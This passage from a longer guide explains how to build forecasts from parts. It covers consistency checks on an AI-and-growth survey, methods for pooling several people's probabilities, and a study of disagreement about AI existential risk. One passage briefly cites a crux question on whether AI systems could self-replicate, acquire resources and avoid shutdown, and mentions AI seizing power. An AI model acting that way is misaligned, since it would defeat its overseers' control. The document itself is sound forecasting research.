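| Public | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 3.0% |

The economists' overall growth forecast hardly differs from the recent average of 2.4%, although they give a 61% probability to moderate or rapid progress in AI. The check suggests that these forecasts are consistent. The economists expect even rapid progress to add only 1.5 percentage points to growth compared with slow progress, and they give it a 14% probability, so it can't raise the overall forecast much.

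A critic who thinks 2.5% is too low therefore has to dispute the 3.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, lists the reasons economists gave for modest forecasts. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants and data centers take years to build. An aging population, trade wars and lower immigration could offset some of the gains. Several economists also doubted that a developed country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 expected scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

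The close match between 2.6% and 2.5% is weaker evidence than it looks. The survey asked for the overall and conditional forecasts in the same question, so a careful economist could make them agree. The comparison also uses medians for a whole group, which can disagree even when every member is coherent. Here are three imaginary forecasters, whose figures are all means, so that weighted averages are exact:

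| Forecaster | Probability of rapid progress | Growth with it | Growth without it | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 10% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Ben | 30% | 4% | 2% | 2.6% |
| Carla | 30% | 10% | 2% | 4.4% |

Each row is correct. But the average probability of rapid progress (21.7%) and the median growth rates (10% with rapid progress and 2% without it) together imply growth of 3.7%, while the median overall forecast is Ben's 2.6%. The AI experts' gap between 3.7% and 3.0% may have arisen in the same way, since their forecasts for the rapid scenario varied a lot, with the middle half ranging from 3.1% to 10.0%.

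Each person's own forecast was also a median, and a median barely responds to an unlikely scenario, however extreme it is. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 14% probability and is sure it would bring growth of 20%. Otherwise, the economist expects growth to follow a bell curve centered on 2.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. Nearly all outcomes below the overall median come from the other 86% of futures, so the median is that curve's 58th percentile (50/86), or 2.7%. The overall mean is 4.9%. This economist could truthfully report a median close to the historical trend, and a reader who took it for a mean would badly underestimate the growth the economist expects.

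### Which answers the researchers questioned

The check has to compare forecasts made by the same person to avoid the problems of group medians. Karger and colleagues did this with seven tests, which they call flags, on each person's median forecasts.

| What raises the flag | Is it an error? |
|---|---|
| The overall forecast and the total implied by the parts differ by more than five times the overall forecast | Usually |
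| The overall forecast is outside the range of the three conditional ones | Yes |
| The forecasts don't rise or fall steadily from slow to moderate to rapid | Not necessarily |
| AI progress pushes the outcome in the opposite direction from more than 85% of respondents' forecasts | Not necessarily |
| AI progress pushes the outcome one way in 2030 and the other way in 2050 | Not necessarily |
| A forecast is outside preset limits, such as −2% to 30% for economic growth | Not necessarily, but it may be a typing error |
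| Unemployment and the shares of three kinds of job add up to more than 100% | Usually |

Unusual but coherent views would trigger several of these flags. One economist wrote that rapid progress might lead to a war or an engineered pandemic and reduce growth to zero. Someone who gave that possibility a lot of weight could forecast lower growth in the rapid scenario than in the moderate one, and trigger two or three flags. The researchers say that many reasonable forecasts may raise a flag, and that they wanted to make sure such answers were intentional.

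The first flag is the full check, the only one that uses the scenario probabilities, and it is extremely loose. Someone whose overall growth forecast is 2.5% raises it only if their scenario forecasts, weighted by probability, imply growth above 15% or below −10%. The flag can never be raised for many other outcomes. If someone expects 61% of adults to be in the labor force, the gap would have to exceed 305 percentage points, but percentages between 0 and 100 can't differ by more than 100 points. Nor can the flag be raised for any other forecast of this kind above about 17%. If the five in the printed formula is not a misprint, the survey hardly tested whether people's probabilities fitted their forecasts.

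The researchers emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters with any flagged answers, showed them those answers and invited them to make changes. They said respondents could keep any answer they had meant, and offered another $50 to anyone who spent substantial time on the review. They did not contact members of the public, many of whom had made the same mistakes.

The researchers excluded forecasts only for failing the range check. If someone's overall forecast for an outcome was still outside the range of their conditional ones, the researchers removed all of that person's forecasts for that outcome and year. The main charts, which show 2030 and 2050 together, leave out anyone who failed in either year. In the economic growth chart, this reduces the number of economists from 69 to 64, AI experts from 52 to 47, superforecasters from 38 to 35, and members of the public from 401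 to 261.

So 7% of the economists and 35% of the public are missing. A fair comparison between the groups would need the number of economists who failed before the emails went out, because the economists then had a chance to correct their answers. Still, more than a third of the public respondents gave an overall growth forecast outside their own range in at least one of the two years, which suggests that the check is worth doing even though it seems too obvious to need.

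The corrections and exclusions didn't change the results much, and the medians for most groups stayed the same or became slightly more conservative. The economists' overall medians stayed at 2.5% for both years, and their forecast for 2030 in the rapid scenario fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. The public's forecast for 2050 in that scenario fell from 5.0% to 4.5%.

A forecast can pass the range check and still be incoherent. Someone might forecast median growth of 2% in the slow scenario, 3% in the moderate one and 8% in the rapid one, give rapid progress a probability of 5%, and put median growth overall at 7%. Because 7% is between 2% and 8%, the person would stay in the sample, but 7% is implausible as the overall median. Growth has a 50% chance of being 3% or less in the moderate scenario, and at least a 50% chance in the slow one. Those two scenarios have 95% of the probability, so the overall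 chance of growth at or below 3% is at least 47.5%. The overall median could be a little above 3%, but it could reach 7% only if growth had almost no chance of falling between 3% and 7%.

### How much of the uncertainty depends on the scenario

The survey can also help explain why people disagree about AI and the economy. They might disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about how a given improvement would affect the economy. Karger and colleagues report that a 2025 analysis by Cunningham supported the first explanation, but their own results support the second.

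They measure spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The law of total variance divides it into two parts:

overall variance = average variance within the scenarios + variance of the scenarios' means.

The survey asked for a 10th and a 90th percentile, as well as a median, only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. The researchers therefore merged the slow and moderate scenarios and worked out the spread of the merged one from the other answers. For economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, the standard deviation is 1.98 points in the rapid scenario and 1.36 points in the merged one, and the two scenarios' typical growth rates are about one point apart. A rough version of the calculation is then

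within scenarios: (14% × 1.98²) + (86% × 1.36²) = 2.14,

between scenarios: 14% × 86% × 1.0² = 0.12.

The second figure is 5.3% of the total of 2.26. The researchers' more careful calculation gives 5.1%. For economists and AI experts together, the share is 5.4% for 2030 and 4.6% for 2050. Learning which of the two scenarios had come true would therefore remove, on average, only about 5% of the variance in these forecasts.

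Most of this variance is not disagreement at all, because each forecaster was personally unsure. The researchers separated that uncertainty from the differences between forecasters, with these results for economists' forecasts up to 2030:

| | Each forecaster's own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

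The right-hand column shows that disagreement about what would happen to growth in a given scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for 0.3%.

A comparison with another survey supports the same conclusion. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts a shorter version of the questions. The median economist there gave rapid progress a probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, but the median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.5% in both. The panels had different members, and the second answered later, so the comparison is imperfect. But if rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 10% to 20% should add only a tenth of a point.

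That arithmetic is also the main reason for caution about the 0.3%, because it multiplies disagreement about the scenarios by the square of the effect that the group expects them to have. Suppose half of the economists had called rapid progress impossible and the other half had given it a 28% probability. That would be a serious dispute about AI, but with an effect of one point, it would account for less than 1% of the variance (14%² × 1.0² = 0.02, out of 2.26). So the result shows that these economists' disagreements about AI progress have little effect on their growth forecasts, not that they agree about AI progress. The middle half of their probabilities for the slow scenario ran from about 17% to 60%.

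The dates reduce the effect further. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the earlier growth forecast covers the five years from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030. A system that arrives in the last months of 2030 can't have contributed to growth in that period. The rapid scenario can affect that forecast only through earlier, weaker systems and the investment needed to build them, so the difference between the scenarios should be small.

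The later forecast has the opposite problem, since it covers growth 14 to 19 years after the panel meets. Two economists may agree that AI progress will be slow up to 2030, while one expects AI to overtake people in 2036 and the other expects it to stall. The calculation counts the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement within a scenario. The paper interprets this as disagreement about economics, although it is about AI. Separating the two would require a survey question about AI capabilities at a date much closer to the forecast period, such as 2045.

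Karger and colleagues discuss a related weakness, which is that two people can have different systems in mind when they think of "rapid progress". One may imagine AI that barely qualifies, and the other AI that is far more capable. The researchers think this had a limited effect, because people whose written answers departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by imagining faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robots. They also capped growth forecasts at 10% when combining them, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. Some experts had forecast much higher growth, so the cap hides how much they thought growth depended on AI.

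Even if the 5% is exactly right, it describes the whole range of growth rates and can be very misleading about the extremes. If growth follows a bell curve in each scenario, centered at 3.3% and 2.3% with the standard deviations above, the chance of growth above 7% is about 3.1% in the rapid scenario and 0.03% otherwise. When these chances are weighted by 14% and 86%, the rapid scenario accounts for about 95% of the total. So forecasting explosive growth still requires a good estimate of P(B), even though the scenario makes little difference to the growth economists consider typical.

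### Forecasts that implied a negative variance

A table in the paper's appendix gives the proportion of forecasts dropped in each group. For growth up to 2030, the figures are 7% for economists, 17% for superforecasters, 22% for AI experts and 38% for the public. The researchers dropped these forecasts only from the variance calculation, and for a reason other than failing the range check.

Finding the variance in the merged slow and moderate scenario required subtracting the rapid scenario's contribution from the overall variance. Sometimes that contribution was larger than the overall variance. For instance, a forecaster might give rapid progress a probability of 40%, with a standard deviation of 2 points in that scenario but only 1 point overall. The overall variance is then 1, but the rapid scenario alone contributes 40% × 2² = 1.6. The merged scenario would need a negative variance,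 which is impossible.

A forecaster can look for the same mistake without fitting any curves. Someone who gives rapid progress a 40% probability, with median growth of 5% if it happens, has implied at least a 20% chance of growth of 5% or more. If their overall 90th percentile is 4%, they have also put the chance of growth above 4% at only 10%. Their medians might not trigger any of the survey's flags, because the mistake is in the tails of the overall forecast, which are too narrow to include a scenario they consider quite likely.

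Some of the dropped forecasts may have been coherent. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each person's three growth figures, and a forecast with a long upper tail doesn't fit one well. They acknowledge that the mismatch could come from the curves rather than the beliefs. The paper is also inconsistent about what share of the economists' forecasts had this problem. The text gives 11% to 21%, depending on the outcome and year, while the table shows about 6% to 16%. The figures therefore indicate only roughly how often people's ranges fail to fit together, and they are a poor basis for ranking the groups.

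### Testing language models

Consistency tests are easier to run on language models than on people. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a general method in which each check combines a logical relation between questions with a condition the answers must meet. In the simplest check, the second question negates the first, so the two probabilities should add up to about 100%. A score measures how badly the answers break the condition, and it is zero only if they satisfy it.

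The paper derives the scores for all its checks in the same way from the logical relations, so that they are comparable. One of its two measures uses arbitrage, the guaranteed profit that a trader makes from a Dutch book. For example, a model that gives an event a probability of 60% and its negation 50% would pay 110 dollars for a pair of tickets that together return 100 dollars, a loss of 10 dollars.

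Testing a split takes four questions: the probability of the breakthrough, of the outcome with it, of the outcome without it, and of the outcome overall. With a language model, a tester can ask each question in a new session, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, as they tend to with people. The tester can also repeat the questions hundreds of times with different wordings to separate a real contradiction from random variation between answers. If a forecasting agent uses code to calculate its overall probability from the parts, that probability will always match them, so the tester has to ask for a direct estimate separately.

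The main advantage of consistency checks is that a tester can find a contradiction in a forecast for 2040 today, without waiting until 2040 to score it against the facts. A model that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, but a model can pass the checks without being accurate. For example, one that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes the negation check perfectly, even though its answers are uninformative.

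### Making the numbers agree

When the parts and the direct estimate disagree, the forecaster should first check that both refer to the same outcome. A direct estimate of "explosive growth" may include recovery from a slump, which the definition used for the parts excludes. If so, the forecaster should restate the direct estimate using that definition, without changing the parts.

If the definitions match, it helps to work out how far each number would have to move to close the gap by itself. In the invented example, the parts give 9.5%. Against a direct estimate of 15%, the possible changes are:

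- raise the probability of the breakthrough from 40% to 66%;
- raise the probability of the growth with the breakthrough from 22.25% to 36%;
- raise the probability of the growth without the breakthrough from 1% to 10%;
- lower the direct estimate to 9.5%.

A forecaster may find some of these absurd and one quite reasonable. The third might remind them that the same system could arrive in 2034, a possibility the original 1% didn't include. Correcting that mistake would be much better than any mathematical compromise.

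If every number still looks defensible, the forecaster can spread the gap over all four, moving the least certain ones the most. To do this, the forecaster gives each number a rough margin of error and multiplies it by the effect that a one-point change in the number has on the total. The result is how much of the gap that number could plausibly explain. A one-point change in the probability of the breakthrough changes the total by 22.25% − 1% = 21.25% of a point, so a margin of 15 points could change the total by about 3.2 points. The forecaster then divides the gap among the four numbers in proportion to the *square* of each result.

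| Number | First answer | Margin | Margin's effect on the total | Share of the 5.5-point gap | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The breakthrough happens | 40% | 15 points | 3.2 points | 22% | 46% |
| Growth with the breakthrough | 22.25% | 8 points | 3.2 points | 22% | 25% |
| Growth without it | 1% | 1 point | 0.6 points | 1% | 1.1% |
| Direct estimate | 15% | 5 points | 5 points | 55% | 12% |

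The breakthrough's 22% of the gap is 1.2 points of the total. Dividing by 0.2125 turns that into a rise of almost 6 points in its own probability. With all the changes made, the parts also give about 12%. Statisticians call this approach weighted least squares. It finds the smallest set of changes that removes the contradiction, when each change is measured against the margin for that number. (The answer is approximate here, because the effect of one part depends slightly on the others.)

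The method assumes that the errors in the four numbers are unrelated. That is doubtful when one person supplies all four, because someone who is too excited about AI will probably overstate every one. The numbers may then agree closely even though they are all too high, and comparing them won't reveal the error. The margins are also guesses, and a forecaster who prefers the direct estimate can protect it by claiming a small margin for it. It is best to write down the margins before calculating the gap, and to keep the original answers next to the new ones so that readers can see how far apart they were.

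## Combining several people's probabilities

A group of forecasters has to make the parts agree with the total, as a single forecaster does, but it also has to merge its members' probabilities, which statisticians call *pooling*. The result can depend on whether the group pools before or after calculating the total. Suppose three people each estimate the probability that the first of two stages succeeds, and the probability that the second succeeds if the first does.

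| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Second person | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Third person | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| Mean | 50% | 50% | 14.3% |

The median of the products is 9%, but the product of the medians is 25%. Using means doesn't fix this, since the mean of the products is 14.3% and the product of the means is still 25%. The 10.7-point gap is the covariance of the two stages, which is negative because the person most hopeful about one stage is least hopeful about the other. When the same people are hopeful about both stages, the mean of the products is higher than the product of the means, which may partly explain why the superforecasters' direct estimates for Carlsmith's premises exceeded the product of their medians.

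### Pooling the parts or the totals

A split has the same problem. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, give an example with two people and two events, A and B:

| | P(A) | P(B\|A) | P(B) without A | Total P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 20% | 40% | 60% | 56% |
| Second person | 80% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Average | 50% | 60% | 45% | 63% |

Averaging the parts and then applying the law of total probability gives (50% × 60%) + (50% × 45%) = 52.5% for B, which is lower than either person's own total.

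The result also depends on which event is conditioned on the other. If the two people give P(A) and then P(B|A), averaging each part makes the probability of both events 30%. If they give P(B) and then P(A|B), it comes to 33.3%, although their beliefs are the same. Averaging their own joint probabilities gives 36%. Pennock and Wellman prove that any rule that pools each part separately must either give answers that depend on the order of the events, override people who all agree, or copy one person.

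It is usually safer to multiply each person's probabilities together before combining the totals, partly because people may define the stages differently. Someone who says 90% and then 10% may have an easy version of the first stage in mind and leave most of the difficulty to the second. Someone who says 10% and then 90% may have done the reverse. Their totals are both 9% and can be compared, even though their answers for each stage can't. Taking the median for each stage first would mix the easy and hard versions, giving 50% twice and a total of 25%.

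When different people supply different parts of a forecast, nobody has an overall probability to contribute, so the group has to pool the parts. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, call this kind of procedure the premise-based approach. The group first pools its probabilities for the basic events, which then constrain the probabilities of everything that depends on them.

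### Two pooling rules

*Linear pooling* takes the arithmetic average of people's probabilities for each scenario. *Geometric pooling*, also called logarithmic pooling, takes the geometric average for each scenario and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Both rules can give some people more weight than others. With weights *w* that sum to 1, the formulas for a scenario S are

linear: P(S) = w₁ × P₁(S) + w₂ × P₂(S) + …

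geometric: P(S) = P₁(S)^w₁ × P₂(S)^w₂ × … / c,

where c is the sum of the numerators over all the scenarios. When there are only two scenarios, geometric pooling is the same as the geometric mean of the odds, which Froolow used to get 1.6%.

The rules behave very differently when a forecaster divides a scenario. Here are two invented people with equal weights:

| | First person | Second person | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
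|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough, many firms have the system | 75% | 5% | 40% | 28.5% |
| Breakthrough, governments restrict it | 5% | 15% | 10% | 12.7% |
| No breakthrough | 20% | 80% | 50% | 58.8% |
| Breakthrough, either way | 80% | 20% | 50% | 41.2% |

For the geometric pool, the square roots of the products in the first three rows are 19.4%, 8.7% and 40%, which add up to 68%. Dividing each by that total gives the figures in the last column. The first two of those figures add up to 41%, which is the pooled probability of the breakthrough.

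Now suppose the group merges the first two rows before pooling. One person gives the breakthrough 80% and the other gives it 20%. The geometric averages for breakthrough and no breakthrough are both 40%, so rescaling makes each 50%. Linear pooling gives the breakthrough 50% whether the group merges the rows before or after pooling.

The geometric pool changes because these people disagree about what would follow the breakthrough as well as about whether it will happen. A geometric average is low when the numbers in it are far apart, so every disagreement about a sub-scenario reduces the breakthrough's pooled probability. If they had agreed on the shares, dividing the breakthrough into sub-scenarios would have made no difference. If the first person were certain that a breakthrough would end in wide availability and the second were certain that it would end in government restriction, each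 sub-scenario would have a zero in its average. Geometric pooling would then give the breakthrough a probability of 0%, although one of them thinks it 80% likely.

Whoever writes the list of scenarios can thus change the pooled forecast even if the list has no psychological effect on anyone.

### What happens when news arrives

With linear pooling, the result can depend on whether people pool their probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the two people learn that the breakthrough has happened. The first person's probability that many firms have the system becomes 75% / 80% = 93.75%, and the second's becomes 5% / 20% = 25%, for an average of 59.4%. If they had pooled before the news, they would have started with 40% for wide availability and 10% for restriction, and updating would have raised the 40% to 40% / 50% = 80%. Geometric pooling gives 69.1% in either order.

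This matters even if no news ever comes, because the disputed number is a sub-scenario's share given the breakthrough, and every split requires such a share. The group gets 80% by giving the first person's share four times as much weight as the second's, because the first person thought the breakthrough four times as likely. That weighting is right for someone who believes that one of the two people is right about everything but doesn't know which, since the breakthrough would be strong evidence for the first. The 59.4% suits someone who trusts both people equally on who would end up with the system, whatever they thought of the breakthrough's chances. But 59.4% is inconsistent with the rest of the linear pool, because multiplying it by the pooled 50% for the breakthrough gives 29.7%, not the 40% in the table.

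Linear pooling can also make stages dependent in the combined forecast when everyone considers them independent. In another of Pennock and Wellman's examples, one person gives two independent events 50% each, and the other gives them 80% and 60%. The average probability that both happen is 36.5%, while the product of the averages is 35.75%. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists this among the standard objections to linear pooling. But it may not be a fault, because if the first event happens, the second person looks more credible, and their higher figure for the second event deserves more weight.

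No one can design a rule without any of these weaknesses. Pennock and Wellman cite a theorem published by Christian Genest in 1984, which considers four requirements:

- if everyone gives the same probabilities, the pool keeps them;
- the pool isn't always just one particular person's opinion;
- merging scenarios before pooling gives the same answer as merging them afterwards;
- updating on evidence before pooling gives the same answer as updating afterwards.

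No rule meets all four requirements when there are three or more scenarios. With only two, the requirements don't conflict because there is nothing to merge. Linear pooling fails the fourth requirement, and geometric pooling fails the third.

Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, who replied that a pool isn't anybody's belief, so it doesn't have to behave like one. That is reasonable when the pool only summarizes a survey, but a ministry that bases its budget on the pool needs the probabilities to be consistent with each other, even if nobody holds them as beliefs.

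Others doubt that the third requirement is desirable. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) imagines a Mr. X who wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. He asks two professors he doesn't know for four probabilities, one for each combination of state and whether Nixon is a human or an extraterrestrial. If one professor thinks Nixon is probably an extraterrestrial, Mr. X should also ignore that professor's opinion about New Jersey. A rule that meets the third requirement gives the same answer whether or not he has seen the detailed probabilities, so it ignores what they reveal about the professor. This is a reason to read everyone's probabilities for the parts before settling their weights. A person whose probabilities for the parts make no sense has probably misread a question, and the total alone may look normal.

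### Which rule is more accurate

Dietrich and List argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that linear pooling can be justified as a procedure but not as a way of getting closer to the truth. For that purpose, they see a better case for the geometric average or for multiplying people's probabilities without taking a root, depending partly on the information behind the opinions.

The right way to combine two people's probabilities depends on whether they saw the same evidence. For example, two people both start at 50%, and each sees evidence that raises their probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If they saw the same evidence, the combined forecast should be 80%. If they saw independent pieces of evidence, someone who knew both would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Any average of the two forecasts gives 80%, which is too low in the second case.

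Ville Satopää and colleagues tested a correction for this in 2014, using forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. They averaged the logarithms of the odds, which is geometric pooling for a yes-or-no question, and then moved the result further from 50%. This was more accurate than several widely used rules. It may not work as well for a forecast about AI in 2040, because people have mostly read the same few reports and overlook the same things, so moving their average towards 0% or 100% could make it less accurate. The test also can't show the problem with merging scenarios, because yes-or-no questions have only two possible answers.

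Which pooling method is more accurate also depends on how forecasts are scored. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) matches linear pooling with scores based on squared error, and geometric pooling with logarithmic scores, which penalize confident mistakes much more heavily.

A reasonable compromise for a forecast built from parts is to use linear pooling for any table of scenarios whose probabilities readers will add up. Geometric pooling is better kept for a single yes-or-no total, calculated for each person before pooling.

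### Two groups that disagreed about AI risk

When people's totals are very far apart, the rule used to combine them can affect the forecast more than anything those people know. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to explain such a gap. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven who were skeptical. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. They spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in pairs on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

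Both groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
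| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The debate hardly narrowed the gap. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress, not to anything the skeptics had said.

The mean of all 22 final forecasts is about 12%. The median is about 2.2%, halfway between the highest skeptic's forecast and the lowest concerned participant's. Geometric pooling of the two groups' medians gives 1.7%. The same forecasts can therefore produce a figure of 12% or 2%, depending on the formula, and adding a few more members to either group would move the overall median a lot. Because a pooled number would mainly reflect who was recruited and which formula was used, the two groups' separate forecasts are much more informative.

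The two groups gave similar probabilities that advanced AI would arrive, but they disagreed about the risk of catastrophe if it did. The median skeptic gave a 90% probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such a system, its probability given the system is 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the skeptics, though these figures are only approximate because they are ratios of medians. The groups still disagreed when the question didn't depend on whether a few people would survive in remote places. The concerned group gave a 32% probability to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the skeptics gave 1%.

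Much of the difference was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included very low human well-being. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

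Some of the disagreement was about more than AI. Skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's account of its own position began with the point that survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics' account of that position left this point out. Soares made the same point in his objection to Carlsmith's chain.

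### How little one question can settle

The organizers also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. The participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four.

One of the best questions was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that AI systems could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics who weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments said such a finding would make them more concerned, and concerned participants said they would worry less if years passed without one. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would reduce the gap between their forecasts by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

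The law of total probability helps explain why the reduction is so small. Each person's forecast is already an average of their forecasts after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose one person is at 25% and another at 1%, and both think a yes is 25% likely. After a yes they would move to 35% and 3%, a gap of 32 points. After a no they would move to 21.7% and 0.3%, a gap of 21.3 points. The expected gap is 24 points, the same as before. A question can narrow the expected gap only if people disagree about how likely a yes is.

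In a second invented case, the person at 25% gives a yes a 60% chance and would move to 35% after a yes or 10% after a no. The person at 1% gives a yes a 10% chance and would move to 5.5% after a yes or 0.5% after a no. An observer who gives a yes a 35% chance would expect the gap between them to shrink from 24 points to 16.5. The real participants apparently had few large disagreements of this kind about the years before 2030. Experts and superforecasters in the institute's earlier tournament had also often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about extinction.

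Where those earlier forecasts differed, the experts have sometimes been closer. They expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A skeptic could accept this result without changing a forecast about 2100, because the dispute was never mainly about progress in mathematics.

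The concerned participants' best cruxes tended to be about alignment, while the skeptics' tended to be about lethal technologies or AI systems seizing power. One crux that mattered to both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a forecaster borrow someone else's way of dividing the problem, enter their own probabilities and see the resulting total. This can reveal a consideration that a questionnaire with fixed parts would miss.

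### Choosing questions with conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues looked for such questions more systematically, by interviewing people to build conditional trees. Each interview lasted about an hour, and extinction meant AI reducing the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The events people named had to be at least 10% likely, and the interviewer usually followed one path of increasingly strong warning signs at three successive dates. Each event in the resulting tree has a factor by which it raises or lowers the probability of what follows.

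Each question received a score, called *value of information*, based on the superforecasters' answers. It measures how much learning the question's outcome would change a forecast on average, weighted by the probability of each outcome. An event that would change the forecast greatly but almost certainly won't happen therefore scores low. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a useful crux for someone who puts the probability of the catastrophe at 25%. The crux is an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%.

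To compare questions, the researchers express the score as a percentage of the most a question could possibly tell someone, which is the answer to the main question itself. One standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For this crux,

entropy now, at 25%: 0.811

expected entropy afterwards: (20% × 0.335) + (80% × 0.878) = 0.769

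reduction: 0.042 / 0.811 = 5.2%.

A skeptic might forecast 1%, but move to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened and to 0.41% if it didn't. Learning whether the event happened would reduce the skeptic's uncertainty by about 9% on average. By this measure, a change of two or three points near zero can reduce uncertainty more than a change of many points near 25%.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their interview questions with the ten most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions with answers by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. But most of the scores were very small. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, scored 6.34%, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.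 A question about mass deaths from AI is unsurprisingly informative about extinction, and the platform questions were chosen for their popularity rather than as warning signs. The eight superforecasters spent a minute or less on many of the questions.

The result also depends on whether the experts' numbers are averaged before or after multiplying. In one diagram, McCaslin and colleagues multiplied the experts' average probability of extinction, 17%, by the average factor for each event. They warn that such average changes can give a very different picture from scores calculated for each person and then averaged. For example, one hypothetical expert puts extinction at 1% and would multiply that by ten if the event happened, while another puts it at 33% and wouldn't change it. Multiplying their average forecast of 17% by their average factor of 5.5 gives 93.5%, but the average of their individual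 forecasts after the event would be 21.5%.

McCaslin and colleagues have since put the extinction question on Metaculus with four of the most informative indicators. Visitors can give a probability for each indicator, and for extinction if the indicator occurs and if it doesn't. Anyone who answers all of these questions can check whether their answers are consistent with their overall probability of extinction before Metaculus combines it with other people's.

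## Whether building from parts improves a forecast, and how to report it

Building a forecast from parts makes it easier to criticize, check and share among several people, but not necessarily more accurate. Its accuracy depends on how mistakes in the parts combine and on whether people judge the parts any better than the whole.

### How errors grow

Suppose a forecaster multiplies six stages, and each probability is typically off by 20% of its value, so that a stage that deserves 60% gets 72% or 48%. If e is the relative error at each stage, the product is wrong by the factor

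(1 + e₁) × (1 + e₂) × … × (1 + e₆) ≈ 1 + e₁ + e₂ + … + e₆,

as long as the errors are small. When the errors are independent, some are positive and some negative, and the typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of stages: √6 × 20% = 49%. When all six go in the same direction, the sum is 6 × 20% = 120%.

The approximation works well for independent errors, where the exact figure is 52%, but badly for correlated errors. Six stages at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. If all six estimates rise to 72%, the product is 13.9%, almost three times as much. If they all fall to 48%, it is 1.2%, about a quarter as much.

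A split is less sensitive to errors because it averages the estimates. In the invented forecast of explosive growth, the four sub-scenarios contribute 15, 6, 0.75 and 0.5 percentage points to the 22.25% probability of growth given the breakthrough. If the shares are right but the probability of growth in each sub-scenario is independently off by 20%, the typical error in the total is √(3² + 1.2² + 0.15² + 0.1²) = 3.2 points, or about 15% of the total. If all four errors go in the same direction, the total is also off by 20%. Errors in the shares tend to offset each other too, because the shares must add up to 100%. Moving five points from "many firms" to "one or two firms" changes the 22.25% by only half a point.

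But the forecaster still has to multiply by the probability of the breakthrough. If that probability is off by 20% too, the product's typical error rises from 15% to about 25%.

Adding scenarios reduces only the part of the error that is independent across them. With equal shares and independent errors of 20%, four scenarios would give a typical error of 10%, and sixteen would give 5%. But real errors are rarely independent. A forecaster who overestimates how quickly firms adopt new technology will overestimate growth in every scenario. If half the variance of each error comes from a shared mistake like this, four scenarios give a typical error of about 16%, and adding more can't bring it below 14%.

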